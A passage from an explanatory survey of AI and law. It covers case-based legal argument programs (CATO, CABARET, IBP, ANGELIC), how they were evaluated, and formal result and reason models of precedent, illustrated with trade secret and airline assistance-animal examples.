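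Now suppose the current case has no security measures, no nondisclosure agreement, and no other factor supporting the conclusion that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy. The defendant can emphasise the distinction by arguing that the earlier plaintiff tried to keep the information secret and the present one did not. The contrast is stronger if the earlier plaintiff also had a nondisclosure agreement, because that case has two signs of effort and the current one has none. It is stronger still if the current plaintiff waived confidentiality.

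The program also has to limit how far up the hierarchy it goes, because at the top it could downplay almost any difference. For example, evidence that information is valuable and evidence of efforts to keep it secret both support the conclusion that it is a trade secret, so a plaintiff who had taken no precautions might point to the information's value instead. But the law requires both value and reasonable efforts at secrecy, so one can't make up for a lack of the other. Courts face a similar choice when they decide how abstractly to read the facts of a precedent.

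CATO uses rules of thumb to choose the level of abstraction. An abstract factor is suitable only if it links directly to the factors at the bottom. This rules out most of the legal issues, because a parallel at that level would be too broad to convince anyone. The case must also contain support for the abstract factor that no stronger factor blocks. When CATO emphasises a distinction, it checks that the two cases do not agree at a higher level, since the opponent could then easily downplay the distinction. If several abstract factors remain, CATO prefers a more abstract one, but only if it brings more of the two cases' factors into the argument.

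Both arguments depend on the links in the hierarchy, which CATO treats as given. According to Roth, Aleven regarded them as "grounded in the common sense of the legal claim". An opponent might dispute one of them, for example by denying that an agreement with a single company shows any effort to keep the information from everyone else. CATO cannot represent that objection. Roth's formal model can, because it allows arguments about whether one statement supports another. But it has no rules of thumb for choosing the most persuasive comparison, and Roth leaves open whether anyone could turn it into an efficient program.

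### Eight argument moves

Aleven and Ashley (1997), in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, list eight moves from which CATO builds its arguments:

1. Draw an analogy to a past case with a favourable outcome.
2. Distinguish a past case with an unfavourable outcome.
3. Downplay the significance of a distinction (new in CATO).
4. Emphasise the significance of a distinction (new in CATO).
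5. Cite a favourable case to emphasise strengths.
6. Cite a favourable case to argue that weaknesses are not fatal.
7. Answer an opponent's case with a more on-point counterexample.
8. Answer an opponent's case with an equally on-point counterexample.

The third and fourth moves need the factor hierarchy, so HYPO could not make them. The others require only a comparison of factors. In the Motorola dispute, for example, the plaintiff first cites Aries, a case that a plaintiff won and that shares two factors with Motorola, a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and security measures (F6). The defendant distinguishes Aries because its products were identical (F18) and because Motorola has four pro-defendant factors that Aries lacks. The defendant then cites Eaton as a counterexample. Eaton is more on point than Aries because it shares F4, F6 and three of those four pro-defendant factors with Motorola.

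The sixth move helps a party with an obvious weakness. Mason had told the distillery's agent about the recipe, and he could cite Boeing to show that a plaintiff can disclose a secret in negotiations and still win.

Like HYPO, CATO produces arguments for both sides and leaves the decision to someone else. Its hierarchy does not include the final question of whether the defendant is liable for misappropriating a trade secret. Later researchers turned CATO's argument moves into formal argument schemes.

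### CATO in the classroom

Aleven and Ashley tested an early version of CATO on 17 first-semester law students at the University of Pittsburgh. This version had 45 cases and no built-in instruction. Seven students worked with the program in pairs for two two-hour sessions, in which Ashley guided them and Aleven typed in their searches. The other ten covered the same material in a classroom, using the commercial case database Westlaw. All took written tests before and after. The instructors who marked the tests did not know CATO's model, and nobody told them that the program had produced some of the answers to the argument questions.

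The two groups did about equally well. In the final test, the CATO group scored 41 per cent on the argument questions and the classroom group 46, a difference that was not statistically significant. CATO's own answers scored 78 per cent, and in both tests they received higher marks than any student's. Aleven and Ashley took this as a sign that students could learn more from the model than they had. They also admitted that the graders might have found CATO's answers easier to follow because they were better organised, or even because they were printed. Since Ashley had guided every session, the study could not show what students would learn from the program alone.

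The main evaluation tested the later version of CATO, which generated its own examples of arguments. It ran for three weeks as part of a second-semester legal writing course for first-year students. A control group learned the same skills in small groups with a highly experienced instructor. The students who used CATO improved significantly in basic argument skills, by about as much as the control group. This is a good result for a program, because small-group teaching by an expert is hard to match.

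But the CATO students did worse when they had to write a legal memo, a longer task that requires combining many arguments. The evaluators also had the program's own work marked blind. It was among the best in the class on the test of argument skills, but below average on the memo. The students' difficulty was therefore probably not only a failure to absorb what CATO could teach them. CATO had taught the component skills one at a time, with much of the distracting complexity removed. Aleven concluded in *An Intelligent Learning Environment for Case-Based Argumentation* that students in such courses should meet that complexity from the start.

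Desai and Ashley later tried teaching the same lesson differently. The original CATO explained to students what was wrong with a bad distinction. In a new version, CATO-Dial, students argued the case in a simulated courtroom, where an opposing lawyer exploited their mistakes and an assistant whispered hints. The participants were 45 undergraduates about to start law school. Only the last two of their eight sessions differed between the groups.

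The groups did not differ significantly on five of the six questions in the final test. The sixth asked students to apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar area, fair use in copyright law. On that question, the courtroom group averaged 6.4 out of 10 and the other group 2. Desai and Ashley concluded that arguing helps students transfer the skill to new material. The evidence is thin, however, because only 15 of the 22 students in the courtroom group and 7 of the 23 in the other provided usable results. The students who dropped out or did too little of the work may have differed from those who stayed, which could partly explain the gap.

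## Dividing a dispute into issues to predict its outcome

CATO grouped its factors under legal issues mainly to organise its arguments. Other programs used issues to decide which precedents and differences to consider. A trade secret claim raises several issues, and a program that compares whole cases can produce an argument about a difference that is relevant only to an issue nobody disputes.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, illustrates the problem with three cases:

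| Case | Pro-plaintiff factors | Pro-defendant factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Security measures (F6), deception (F26) | Disclosed to outsiders (F10), obtainable elsewhere (F24) | Plaintiff |
| NoMeasures | Bribed an employee (F2) | F10, F24 | Defendant |
| Bribed | F2, F6 | F10, reverse-engineerable (F16) | Undecided |

In the current case, Bribed, the plaintiff cites Deceived. The defendant can reply that nobody deceived anyone this time, and that the information could be learned by examining the product. The defendant can also cite as a counter-example NoMeasures, which shares two factors with Bribed, as many as Deceived does.

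Most of this reply no longer applies if the program takes one issue at a time. Bribery and deception are both improper means, and the defendant has no factor to counter either, so it does not matter which one occurred. NoMeasures is not a counter-example on secrecy, because the plaintiff there had taken no security measures. Only the point about reverse engineering remains, and the plaintiff can answer it with the cocktail case, in which the court protected Mason's recipe although others could easily copy it. Mason complained of a breach of confidence, not a bribe, but that does not affect whether a recipe can be a trade secret. Dividing the dispute into issues therefore also lets the program use more precedents.

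The result depends on which factors belong to which issue. Bench-Capon counts security measures as evidence both that the information is valuable and that the plaintiff kept it secret. Otherwise the plaintiff in Bribed would have no factor to set against reverse engineering on the issue of value. Other researchers have assigned factors to issues differently.

### CABARET and the home office

Edwina Rissland and David Skalak used rules to narrow the comparison in CABARET, a program from the early 1990s about a US income tax deduction. Section 280A of the Internal Revenue Code lets some people deduct the cost of an office at home. They must use the office exclusively for certain purposes, for example as their principal place of business or a place to meet clients. An employee must also use it for the convenience of the employer. A program can represent these conditions as rules, but the rules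 do not settle what counts as a "principal place of business", which courts have worked out case by case.

CABARET has one component that reasons with rules and another that reasons with cases, and neither is in charge. A separate set of control rules looks at what each has found and decides what to do next. The program's strategy depends on whether the facts meet the conditions of a rule and on which side it is arguing for:

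| | Conditions met | Conditions not met |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the rule's conclusion | Confirm that the rule applies | Broaden the rule |
| Arguing against it | Discredit the rule | Confirm that the rule does not apply |

It then looks for precedents to carry out the strategy. To broaden a rule, for instance, it can cite a case in which a taxpayer won without meeting the same condition, and argue that the condition was not necessary.

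Suppose a professor does most of her writing in a study at home, and the tax authority objects that her principal place of business is the university. The relevant precedents are those about the term "principal place of business". If a taxpayer in one of them also let guests sleep in the office, that bears on a different condition, whether the use was exclusive. According to Bench-Capon's survey of HYPO's successors, CABARET's rules leave fewer irrelevant distinctions, and each precedent governs more cases because differences about other terms no longer count.

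### Issue-Based Prediction

CABARET generated arguments and left the verdict to others. Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003) combined rules and cases in a similar way to predict outcomes, in a program called Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP. Its rules form what they called a logical model of trade secret misappropriation, which they took from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. The plaintiff wins if and only if

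V ∧ S ∧ ((C ∧ U) ∨ I),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In words, the information must be valuable (V) and the plaintiff must have maintained its secrecy (S). In addition, the defendant must either have used it (U) in breach of a confidential relationship (C), or have obtained it by improper means (I). The survey lists which of CATO's factors bear on each issue, and these are most of them:

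| Issue | For the plaintiff | For the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| V: Information valuable | F8 competitive advantage, F15 unique product | F16 reverse-engineerable, F20 known to competitors, F24 obtainable elsewhere, F27 disclosed in a public forum |
| S: Secrecy maintained | F4 nondisclosure agreement, F6 security measures, F12 restrictions on outsiders | F10 disclosed to outsiders, F19 no security measures |
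| C: Confidential relationship | F4, F13 noncompetition agreement, F21 knew information was confidential | F1 disclosed in negotiations, F23 waiver |
| U: Information used | F7 employee brought tools, F8, F14 restricted materials used, F18 identical products | F17 independently generated, F25 reverse-engineered |
| I: Improper means | F2 bribed an employee, F7, F14, F22 invasive techniques, F26 deception | F17, F25 |

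IBP predicts the winner of each issue and puts the answers into the formula. The following steps combine the summary in Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2022), *Thirty years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, with *Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version of the program:

1. If no factor in the current case bears on an issue, the issue is not raised. The open-source version then assumes that the plaintiff wins it, except for improper means, where there is no default.
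2. If all the factors on an issue favour the same side, IBP predicts that side, unless all of them are weak.
3. If the factors conflict, IBP retrieves the precedents that contain all of the current case's factors on that issue. If the same side won all of them, it predicts that side.
4. If the precedents disagree, IBP forms the hypothesis that the side with more wins will win again. It then tries to explain away each precedent that went the other way.
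5. If there are no such precedents, IBP searches again, leaving out one pro-plaintiff factor at a time. It predicts the plaintiff if every one of these searches favours the plaintiff, and otherwise abstains.

The fifth step is a kind of a fortiori argument. If plaintiffs have won without one of the current plaintiff's strengths, the current plaintiff should win with it.

IBP tries to explain away a contrary precedent by finding a knock-out factor that the precedent has and the current case lacks. A knock-out factor represents conduct that trade secret law typically condemns or encourages. It must also make a win for its side at least 80 per cent more likely than the baseline, which is how often that side wins in general. A weak factor makes a win less than 20 per cent more likely than the baseline. If plaintiffs win half of all cases, for example, they must win at least 90 per cent of the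 cases with a pro-plaintiff knock-out factor, and fewer than 60 per cent of those with a weak one. These thresholds depend heavily on the mix of cases. A side that already won 60 per cent of the time could have no knock-out factors at all, because an 80 per cent increase would put its win rate above 100 per cent.

Knock-out factors matter because the case base records who won each case but not who won each issue. A plaintiff who won must have succeeded on both value and secrecy, but one who lost may have failed on only one of them. For example, a plaintiff with elaborate security measures might have lost after revealing the secret in a public forum. That loss is weak evidence about whether such measures are adequate when the secret has not been made public. The trade secret database in the open-source version has two knock-out factors, public disclosure (F27) and a complete lack of security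 measures (F19).

In the cocktail case, two issues are contested. The first is whether the recipe was valuable. It was unique to Mason's tavern (F15), but anyone could work it out from the drink (F16), so IBP needs precedents with both factors to decide. The second is whether there was a confidential relationship. Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations (F1) to someone who knew it was confidential (F21). Boeing's case has both factors and Boeing won, which supports Mason. The only factor on secrecy is Mason's security measures (F6), so Mason wins that issue if F6 is not weak. On use, Desai and Ashley list identical products (F18), which favours Mason. Bench-Capon lists no factor on use, in which case the open-source version gives Mason the issue by default. Nothing suggests improper means, but Mason can win without showing any.

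CATO would let the distillery distinguish Boeing on four grounds. On the issue of the confidential relationship, IBP ignores three of them because they concern other issues. The fourth, that only Boeing had a nondisclosure agreement (F4), does bear on this issue. But IBP looks for precedents that contain the current case's factors, and accepts a favourable precedent even if it contains more. It would therefore miss this distinction, which a lawyer would certainly raise.

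### The comparison with CATO and HYPO

Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, evaluated IBP against versions of CATO and HYPO and several machine learning programs. The test used CATO's 148 cases and 36 new ones, 184 in total, although some accounts give 186. The program predicted each case from all the others. Bench-Capon's survey reports these results, to which the last column adds some arithmetic:

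| Program | Correct, out of all cases | Abstentions | Correct, out of cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.8% | 1 | about 92% |
| CATO | 77% | 22 | about 88% |
| HYPO | 67.9% | 50 | 93.3% |

HYPO came last because it abstained so often. When it did make a prediction, it was right at least as often as IBP. Random guesses on the other 50 cases would have brought its accuracy to about 82 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to both older programs, because their designers never meant them to predict outcomes.

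IBP's advantage is in the cases where HYPO, which compares whole cases, abstained. IBP predicted about 169 outcomes correctly. HYPO decided only 134 cases, so IBP must have been right in at least 70 per cent (35) of the 50 cases on which HYPO abstained. Those 50 cases were presumably harder, with strong precedents on both sides.

Brüninghaus and Ashley had also found that IBP did better than either its logical model or its cases alone. The model cannot resolve an issue on which the factors conflict, and using the cases without the model reintroduces the irrelevant distinctions. The evidence that IBP is better than machine learning is weaker, because the best learning program predicted 88 per cent of the cases correctly, only about seven fewer than IBP.

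### ANGELIC

In the 2010s, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon developed ANGELIC, a method for turning a whole area of law into a tree of concepts. The final verdict is at the top of the tree and the factors are at the bottom. Formally, the tree is an abstract dialectical framework, which means that every node above the bottom has an acceptance condition that depends only on its children. If ch(n) is the set of children of node n, the condition is a function

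Cₙ : 2^ch(n) → {accept, reject},

where 2^ch(n) is the set of all combinations of children. A program starts with the factors and works upwards until it reaches the verdict.

Bench-Capon's 2021 paper includes a framework of this kind for trade secrets. One node asks whether the plaintiff took adequate measures with regard to outsiders, and its condition consists of three tests, in order:

1. Accept if the plaintiff restricted what outsiders could do with the information (F12).
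2. Otherwise, reject if the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders (F10).
3. Otherwise, accept.

Boeing had disclosed its designs to outsiders but under restrictions, so the first test applies and the node is accepted. The order of the tests represents a priority between the two factors, which Bench-Capon takes from an earlier decision, *Trandes*. IBP retrieves precedents for each new case, whereas here the analyst has already written their effect into the conditions and can correct one condition without changing the others.

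Small nodes also need fewer precedents. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, far more than courts will ever decide. But no node in Bench-Capon's tree has more than five children, so none has more than 32 combinations. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 precedents could settle the entire tree. Those precedents would have to cover the right combinations, though, and courts can only decide the disputes that people bring to them. In a young area of law, many nodes would have no precedent to fix their conditions, so someone would have to weigh the factors instead. The estimate also doesn't show whether precedents bind courts issue by issue.

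Most of the case descriptions used for IBP were not available to other researchers, so ANGELIC's developers could test their trade secret programs on only 32 cases. According to Bench-Capon's survey, one version got 25 right, another got 29, and the two best got 31 each. The same shortage of cases also affected tests of AGATHA, a program that searches for theories that explain the precedents.

### Small samples and hindsight

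The scores do not show whether ANGELIC or IBP is the better method. ANGELIC's best score, 97 per cent, is higher than IBP's 92, but it comes from only 32 cases, so each case changes it by about three percentage points. Even if those cases were a random sample of trade secret disputes, 31 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 84 to 99 per cent, and the range for IBP would be about 87 to 95. One of the two best ANGELIC versions is also labelled "refined". If its developers refined it after seeing which of these cases an earlier version got wrong, part of the improvement may not carry over to new cases.

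A larger sample would not remove the problem of hindsight. The programs are not given the outcome of the case they are predicting, but the people who assigned its factors worked from a decided case and could know who had won. Some factors leave them considerable discretion. If a plaintiff took only some precautions, an analyst who knows that the plaintiff lost may be more likely to decide that they do not count as security measures (F6). The judge's opinion can encourage this, because judges write opinions to justify the result. IBP's accuracy fell to 64 per cent when a program called SMILE assigned the factors from case summaries, but the drop does not measure the effect of hindsight, because it was largely due to SMILE's many mistakes.

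In his commentary on IBP in Sartor and colleagues' review, Henry Prakken points out that a real prediction has to start from documents that exist before the judgment, which often give much less reliable information about the case. He cites research on the European Court of Human Rights by Masha Medvedeva and colleagues, who found that predictions were considerably less accurate with documents available before the decision than with those available afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested IBP this way.

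Prakken also objects that IBP predicts what a court will do without reasoning about what it should do. A lawyer can't argue to a judge that a client should win because most similar plaintiffs did, or because a factor usually goes with victory. Ashley and Bruninghaus (2006), in *Computer Models for Legal Prediction*, accept that relying on such predictions would be risky for purposes like estimating a settlement's value. They see the program's practical value partly in its explanations, which show the user the counter-examples to a prediction and how the program tried to explain them away. Prakken replies that nobody has tested whether lawyers find these explanations useful.

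Accuracy here means agreement with past decisions, some of which may have been wrong. In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken (2021) imagine a rule that all judges must follow a program's predictions. The program's accuracy would rise to 100 per cent, even if it had learned from mistaken decisions that the judges were now repeating.

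## Precedents as priorities among reasons

A judge needs to know what the precedents require, rather than which side usually wins. Prakken had worked on this problem with Giovanni Sartor long before he criticised IBP. Their paper *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game* (1998) represents a precedent as the arguments for each side, together with the argument that settled the conflict between them. They used this representation in a formal game between two disputants, but their simple way of rewriting cases as rules had the most influence on later research.

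### Two rules and a priority

In Prakken and Sartor's method, as Bench-Capon presents it, each precedent becomes two defeasible rules and a priority between them. One rule lists all the factors that favoured the plaintiff and concludes that the plaintiff should win. The other does the same for the defendant. The priority records which rule prevailed. The case that Boeing won, which Mason's side cited in the cocktail dispute, becomes:

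- r₁: F4 ∧ F6 ∧ F12 ∧ F14 ∧ F21 → the plaintiff wins
- r₂: F1 ∧ F10 → the defendant wins
- r₁ > r₂, because Boeing won

If an extra factor never hurts the side it favours, the priority also covers other cases through the a fortiori argument, restated here with rules. A plaintiff with at least Boeing's five strengths should beat a defendant who can point only to disclosures in negotiations (F1), disclosures to outsiders (F10), or both.

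Precedents leave most conflicts between sets of factors open. Bench-Capon, in *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* (1999), gives an example with three pro-plaintiff factors (A, B and C) and three pro-defendant factors (D, E and F). The plaintiff won a case with A, B, C, D and E, and the defendant won a case with A, D and E. It follows that A, B and C together beat D, E, or both, and that D and E together beat A, with or without F. That settles five of the 49 possible conflicts between a set of pro-plaintiff factors and a set of pro-defendant factors. (Bench-Capon's figure of seven out of 64 includes empty sets.) Neither precedent decides a new case with A, B, D and E, because it lacks C, which the plaintiff had in the first case, and includes B, which the plaintiff did not have in the second.

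Each of CATO's 67 million combinations of factors pairs one of 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of pro-plaintiff factors with one of 8,192 possible sets of pro-defendant factors. Boeing's case settles 1,024 of these pairs, because 256 pro-plaintiff sets contain all five of its pro-plaintiff factors and four pro-defendant sets contain nothing beyond its two pro-defendant factors. Even if CATO had 148 precedents that each settled this many pairs, with no overlap, they would settle fewer than one pair in 400. Many of the other pairs may never come up in court, so precedents could settle a higher share of real disputes.

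Prakken and Sartor let a disputant broaden a rule by deleting some of its conditions, so that it applies to more cases. Prakken gives an example in *Adversarial Reasoning with Precedents* about fiscal domicile, the country where a person counts as resident for tax. One precedent yields the rule that a person with domestic citizenship and a domestic company who is absent only briefly has not changed domicile. Without the citizenship condition, the rule also covers foreigners.

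A broadened rule keeps the priority of the original. Bench-Capon objects in his survey that nothing justifies this until a judge endorses it. Mason, for instance, could broaden r₁ to F6 ∧ F21, which his case satisfies. The distillery could reply that Boeing won with the help of a nondisclosure agreement, and that r₁ never had to overcome a product that anyone could reverse-engineer (F16). The rules identify exactly which comparison the court still has to make.

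### Alexander's three models

In 1989 the legal philosopher Larry Alexander set out three models of how a precedent might constrain later courts. On the natural model, a past decision is one consideration among others in finding the right answer. It might matter because people have relied on it, for example, but it has no special authority. On the rule model, a precedent lays down a rule that later courts must apply without narrowing it or distinguishing the new case. On the result model, a precedent controls all a fortiori cases and no others.

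Alexander preferred the rule model. He and Emily Sherwin have also argued that analogy is not a separate kind of legal reasoning. Any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, so a lawyer who calls them alike needs a standard for which resemblances count. If the earlier court set the standard, the later court is following a rule. If the later court chooses the standard, it is making an ordinary moral judgment, and the precedent has not constrained it. On this view, a court that distinguishes a binding precedent is changing the law.

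John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, set out to answer Alexander, first by defending the result model and then by developing a fourth position, the reason model. This model builds on Prakken and Sartor's priorities and on Grant Lamond's idea that a precedent records which reasons outweighed which.

### The result and reason models defined

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the following definitions, which largely follow Horty. Let s be one side of a dispute and t the other. A fact situation X is a set of factors, where Xₛ is the subset that favours s and Xₜ the subset that favours t. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A case is a triple (X, R, s), meaning that s won in situation X and the court gave R as its reason. R must be a subset of Xₛ, so a court can cite only factors that are present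 and favour the winner.

The result model ignores R. A court must decide a new situation Y for s if the case base contains a case (X, R, s) such that

Xₛ ⊆ Yₛ and Yₜ ⊆ Xₜ.

This is an a fortiori case, in which the position of s is no weaker than in the precedent and that of t is no stronger. If no precedent meets this condition, the court is free to decide for t.

The reason model takes more steps:

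1. **Priority from a case.** In a case (X, R, s), the court judged R to be stronger than everything on the losing side. So any reason that contains R outranks any reason that consists only of factors in Xₜ.
2. **Priority from a case base.** One reason outranks another if it does so according to at least one case.
3. **Consistency.** A case base is inconsistent if it contains two reasons that outrank each other.
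4. **Permitted decisions.** A court may decide for a side on a given reason if adding the new decision leaves the case base consistent.
5. **Required decisions.** A court must decide for a side if no reason would permit a decision for its opponent.

These steps reduce to a short test. A new decision for t in situation Y, on the reason T, contradicts the precedent (X, R, s) exactly when

R ⊆ Yₛ and T ⊆ Xₜ.

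In other words, the earlier court's reason applies again, and the new court's reason is one that already lost. To avoid a contradiction, a court that wants to decide for t should include at least one factor that was absent from the precedent. Its best chance is to cite everything in t's favour. So s must win if some precedent satisfies

R ⊆ Yₛ and Yₜ ⊆ Xₜ.

The reason model differs from the result model only in using R in place of Xₛ. Since R is part of Xₛ, a precedent that binds under the result model also binds under the reason model, but not always the other way round. The two models agree completely if every court cites all the factors in the winner's favour.

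A court that cites fewer factors in its reason therefore constrains later courts more. If the court in Boeing's case had relied only on security measures (F6) and the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21), its decision would settle 8,192 pairs of reasons instead of 1,024. Even then it would not decide Mason's case, because the distillery can point to F16, which was absent from Boeing's. But a court could not rule for the distillery merely because Mason had disclosed the recipe in negotiations. Boeing had made the same kind of disclosure, and the court had found the reasons for Boeing stronger.

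### A crocodile and an assistance dog

Mullins illustrates the reason model with an airline that refuses to carry passengers' animals. In the precedent, a passenger wanted to bring a pet crocodile and claimed that the refusal was discriminatory. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but it posed a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The court ruled for the airline because of the risk, so the precedent gives the risk priority over the use of a leash or cage.

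The next passenger brings a dog. It is also on a leash and also poses a risk, but it is an assistance animal. The court could rule in four ways:

| Winner | Reason given | Permitted? | Effect on the priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | The leash | No | The leash would outrank the risk, contradicting the crocodile case |
| Passenger | Assistance animal | Yes | Being an assistance animal outranks the risk |
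| Passenger | Assistance animal and leash | Yes | The two together outrank the risk |
| Airline | The risk | Yes | The risk outranks both of the passenger's factors together |

The crocodile case leaves the outcome open but restricts the grounds for it. Under the result model, however, the precedent does not apply, because the dog's owner has a strength that the crocodile's owner lacked. The court may then rule for the passenger without giving any particular reason.

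Suppose the court rules for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal. A third passenger then has an assistance dog that poses the same risk but is not on a leash. On the reason model this passenger must win, because the second court held that being an assistance animal outweighs the risk, and the airline has no new factor to cite. On the result model the airline may still win, because the second passenger's dog was on a leash and this one is not, which makes the third passenger's case weaker than the precedent.

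The example gives each model some intuitive support. The second court did not mention the leash, and a lawyer could reasonably say the leash should not matter now. But that court never had to consider a loose dog, and might have ruled differently if it had. The choice between the models depends on how much authority a court has over cases it has not seen.

### Building an ordering case by case

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts are best thought of as generating a social priority ordering on reasons, rather than as creating and modifying rules. Each court adds to the ordering by weighing only the reasons in the dispute before it, and later courts have to respect the result. Horty's book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) develops the account and extends it to open-textured terms and to exceptions to general rules.

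In the more traditional view, a precedent creates a rule, and later courts may narrow it by adding conditions as long as the narrowed rule still gives the same result in the earlier case. The philosopher Joseph Raz set out these limits, building on work by A.W.B. Simpson. Horty proved that this view and the reason model permit the same decisions.

The airline cases show why. The crocodile case creates the rule that an airline may refuse an animal that poses a risk. The second court may add "unless it is an assistance animal", because the crocodile was not one, so the airline still wins the earlier case. The court may not add "unless it is on a leash or in a cage", because that exception would have covered the crocodile, and its owner should then have won. This forbidden exception matches the forbidden reason in the table.

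The idea of a shared ordering helps to explain Raz's limits, including why a court that can improve a rule may do so only by adding conditions. On Horty's account, an exception for leashed animals would reverse a comparison made by an earlier court, whereas an exception for assistance animals would settle a comparison that no court has made before.

This is a good answer to Alexander's claim that a precedent must either lay down a fixed rule or leave later courts to their own moral judgment, because courts can be bound by earlier comparisons and still be free to make new ones. But given the equivalence, a sceptic can describe the same practice as following rules that courts may amend within limits. Horty's definitions also do not explain why some similarities count and others don't. They start from a list of factors and the side each one favours, so someone must already have decided that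 a leash matters and the dog's colour does not.

The ordering also depends on which disputes reach the courts first. Suppose the case of the unleashed assistance dog had come before that of the leashed one, and the airline had won because of the risk. The risk would then outrank the leash in one case and the dog's assistance role in another. A court deciding about the leashed assistance dog could not rule for the passenger on either ground alone, although the assistance role was enough by itself in the original sequence. The court could still cite both grounds together, because no court would have weighed that combination against the risk.

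Horty and Bench-Capon defend this treatment of combinations in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). Lamond had suggested that each precedent adds to a list of facts that are not enough to defeat its reason. They object that because the facts are listed one at a time, the list cannot show that two facts might together defeat the reason after each has failed alone. They add that one factor may outweigh several, and that the number of factors in a reason should carry no weight because it depends on how finely the analyst divides the facts.

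The definitions do not quite guarantee an ordering, because they allow priorities to form a circle. Suppose there are four cases with one factor on each side. The risk outweighs a leash, being an assistance animal outweighs the risk, failure to give the airline notice outweighs being an assistance animal, and a leash outweighs failure to give notice. The case base still counts as consistent, because there are no two reasons that each outweigh the other directly. Bench-Capon's 1999 version joins all the comparisons into a single partial order and forbids circles. That is tidier, but courts would then have to follow comparisons that no court had made and that emerge only from a chain of cases.

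### When an extra factor weakens a case

Both models assume that adding a factor never hurts the side it favours. Without this assumption, a court could not treat a case with more pro-plaintiff factors as stronger for the plaintiff, and even an a fortiori argument might fail.

Factors can interact, however. Heat may be a reason not to go jogging, and so may rain, but rain on a hot day can be a reason to go. Prakken and Sartor gave a similar legal example, in which two factors each favour one side but together favour the other. They therefore treated the assumption as a default that an arguer can defeat, whereas HYPO and CATO built it in.

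Horty and Bench-Capon reply to a version of the jogging example by separating facts from factors. The example has two facts, heat and rain, but three factors: hot, wet, and hot-and-wet. A day that is both hot and wet has a different factor from a day that is only hot, so it is not a stronger instance of the same case.

This saves the assumption but gives the analyst more work. CATO's 26 factors form 325 pairs, any of which might need its own factor, and the precedents may be the only evidence of which pairs do. Suppose a court decides against a plaintiff who seemed to have a stronger case than an earlier winner. The court may have made a mistake, or the law may have changed. But the decision may also reveal a combination that the analyst overlooked, in which case the older cases have to be redescribed too. If analysts can always add a factor after a surprising decision, it is hard to say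 what decision would count against the theory.

### Narrowing a precedent after the fact

Horty's definitions also treat each court's reason as fixed, and Mullins asks what happens if later courts may change it. For example, a court that wants to rule against the passenger with the unleashed assistance dog might declare that the earlier passenger won because the dog was an assistance animal *and* on a leash. The earlier court mentioned only that it was an assistance animal, but the leash was among the facts. The precedent would then no longer apply to the new case.

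Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and notes that courts do it. The English doctrine of common employment, for example, protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reinterpreting earlier precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme version, in which a court confines a case "to its particular facts".

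Formally, the court replaces the reason R in a case (X, R, s) with a larger reason R′, where

R ⊆ R′ ⊆ Xₛ.

A court that rereads a precedent cannot change who won or add a fact that the case did not contain. For example, it could not reread the crocodile case as depending partly on the passenger's failure to give notice, because the passenger did give notice.

But a court can keep adding factors until R′ includes everything in Xₛ. If courts do this to every precedent, R and Xₛ become the same, and the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, since that was the only difference between them. This is a serious problem for Horty's view, because the reason model was supposed to show that the reasons courts give have some binding force of their own.

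One way to avoid this problem might be to treat the absence of a leash as a factor for the airline, so that the court could distinguish the precedent in the ordinary way, without reinterpreting it. This seems natural for dogs, but Mullins doubts that it works in general. A court may not know whether an animal was on a leash, and lack of evidence for a fact is not always evidence against it. The absence of a factor may also favour neither side, as with the absence of bribery in trade secret law. Mullins also cites Gabriel Broughton's finding that one very plausible way of adding negative factors to the reason model makes it collapse too.

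Horty's own response is that this kind of rereading is not distinguishing at all, but an implied form of overruling. Mullins largely agrees, but calls it *constrained* overruling, because some of the precedent survives. The difference shows in the priorities that remain from the case of the leashed assistance dog:

| What the later court does | What still outranks the risk |
|---|---|
| Leaves the precedent alone | Being an assistance animal, with or without a leash |
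| Rereads it to include the leash | Being an assistance animal together with a leash |
| Overrules it | Nothing |

Distinguishing a precedent, by contrast, removes no priorities and adds new ones. Mullins traces this difference to the limits of a court's authority. A court has power to decide only on the facts before it, so a later court that relies on a new fact does not contradict the earlier one. A later court that rereads the reason takes back part of what the earlier court decided, which requires a special power. Mullins therefore suggests that rereading may belong only in courts that can also overrule precedents. Even there, rereading cannot make the case base inconsistent or release a court from a result that the result model requires.

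This reply makes the collapse less serious. It matters little for a court that can overrule a precedent, because that court was never strictly bound by the precedent's reason. Lower courts are the harder case, because the reason model keeps its full force for them only if they may not reread precedents, and lawyers disagree about whether they may. Rupert Cross and J.W. Harris, in their treatise on precedent in English law, treat rereading and distinguishing as uses of the same power. The American scholar Richard Re would allow courts to narrow a precedent only if it is ambiguous, and regards narrowing an unambiguous one as partial overruling.

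Mullins also considers whether other cases might keep a precedent's reason from changing. Suppose another passenger had an assistance animal that posed a risk and was not on a leash, but had bought a separate ticket for it. This passenger also won because the animal was an assistance animal. Mullins counts two cases as related if they share a reason and at least one factor on the losing side. If a court had to reread related cases in the same way, it could not add the leash to the reason, because the second animal had none, or the ticket, because the first passenger had not bought one. The court could add only factors present in all the related cases, so the reason would become harder to change each time a court applied it to different facts.

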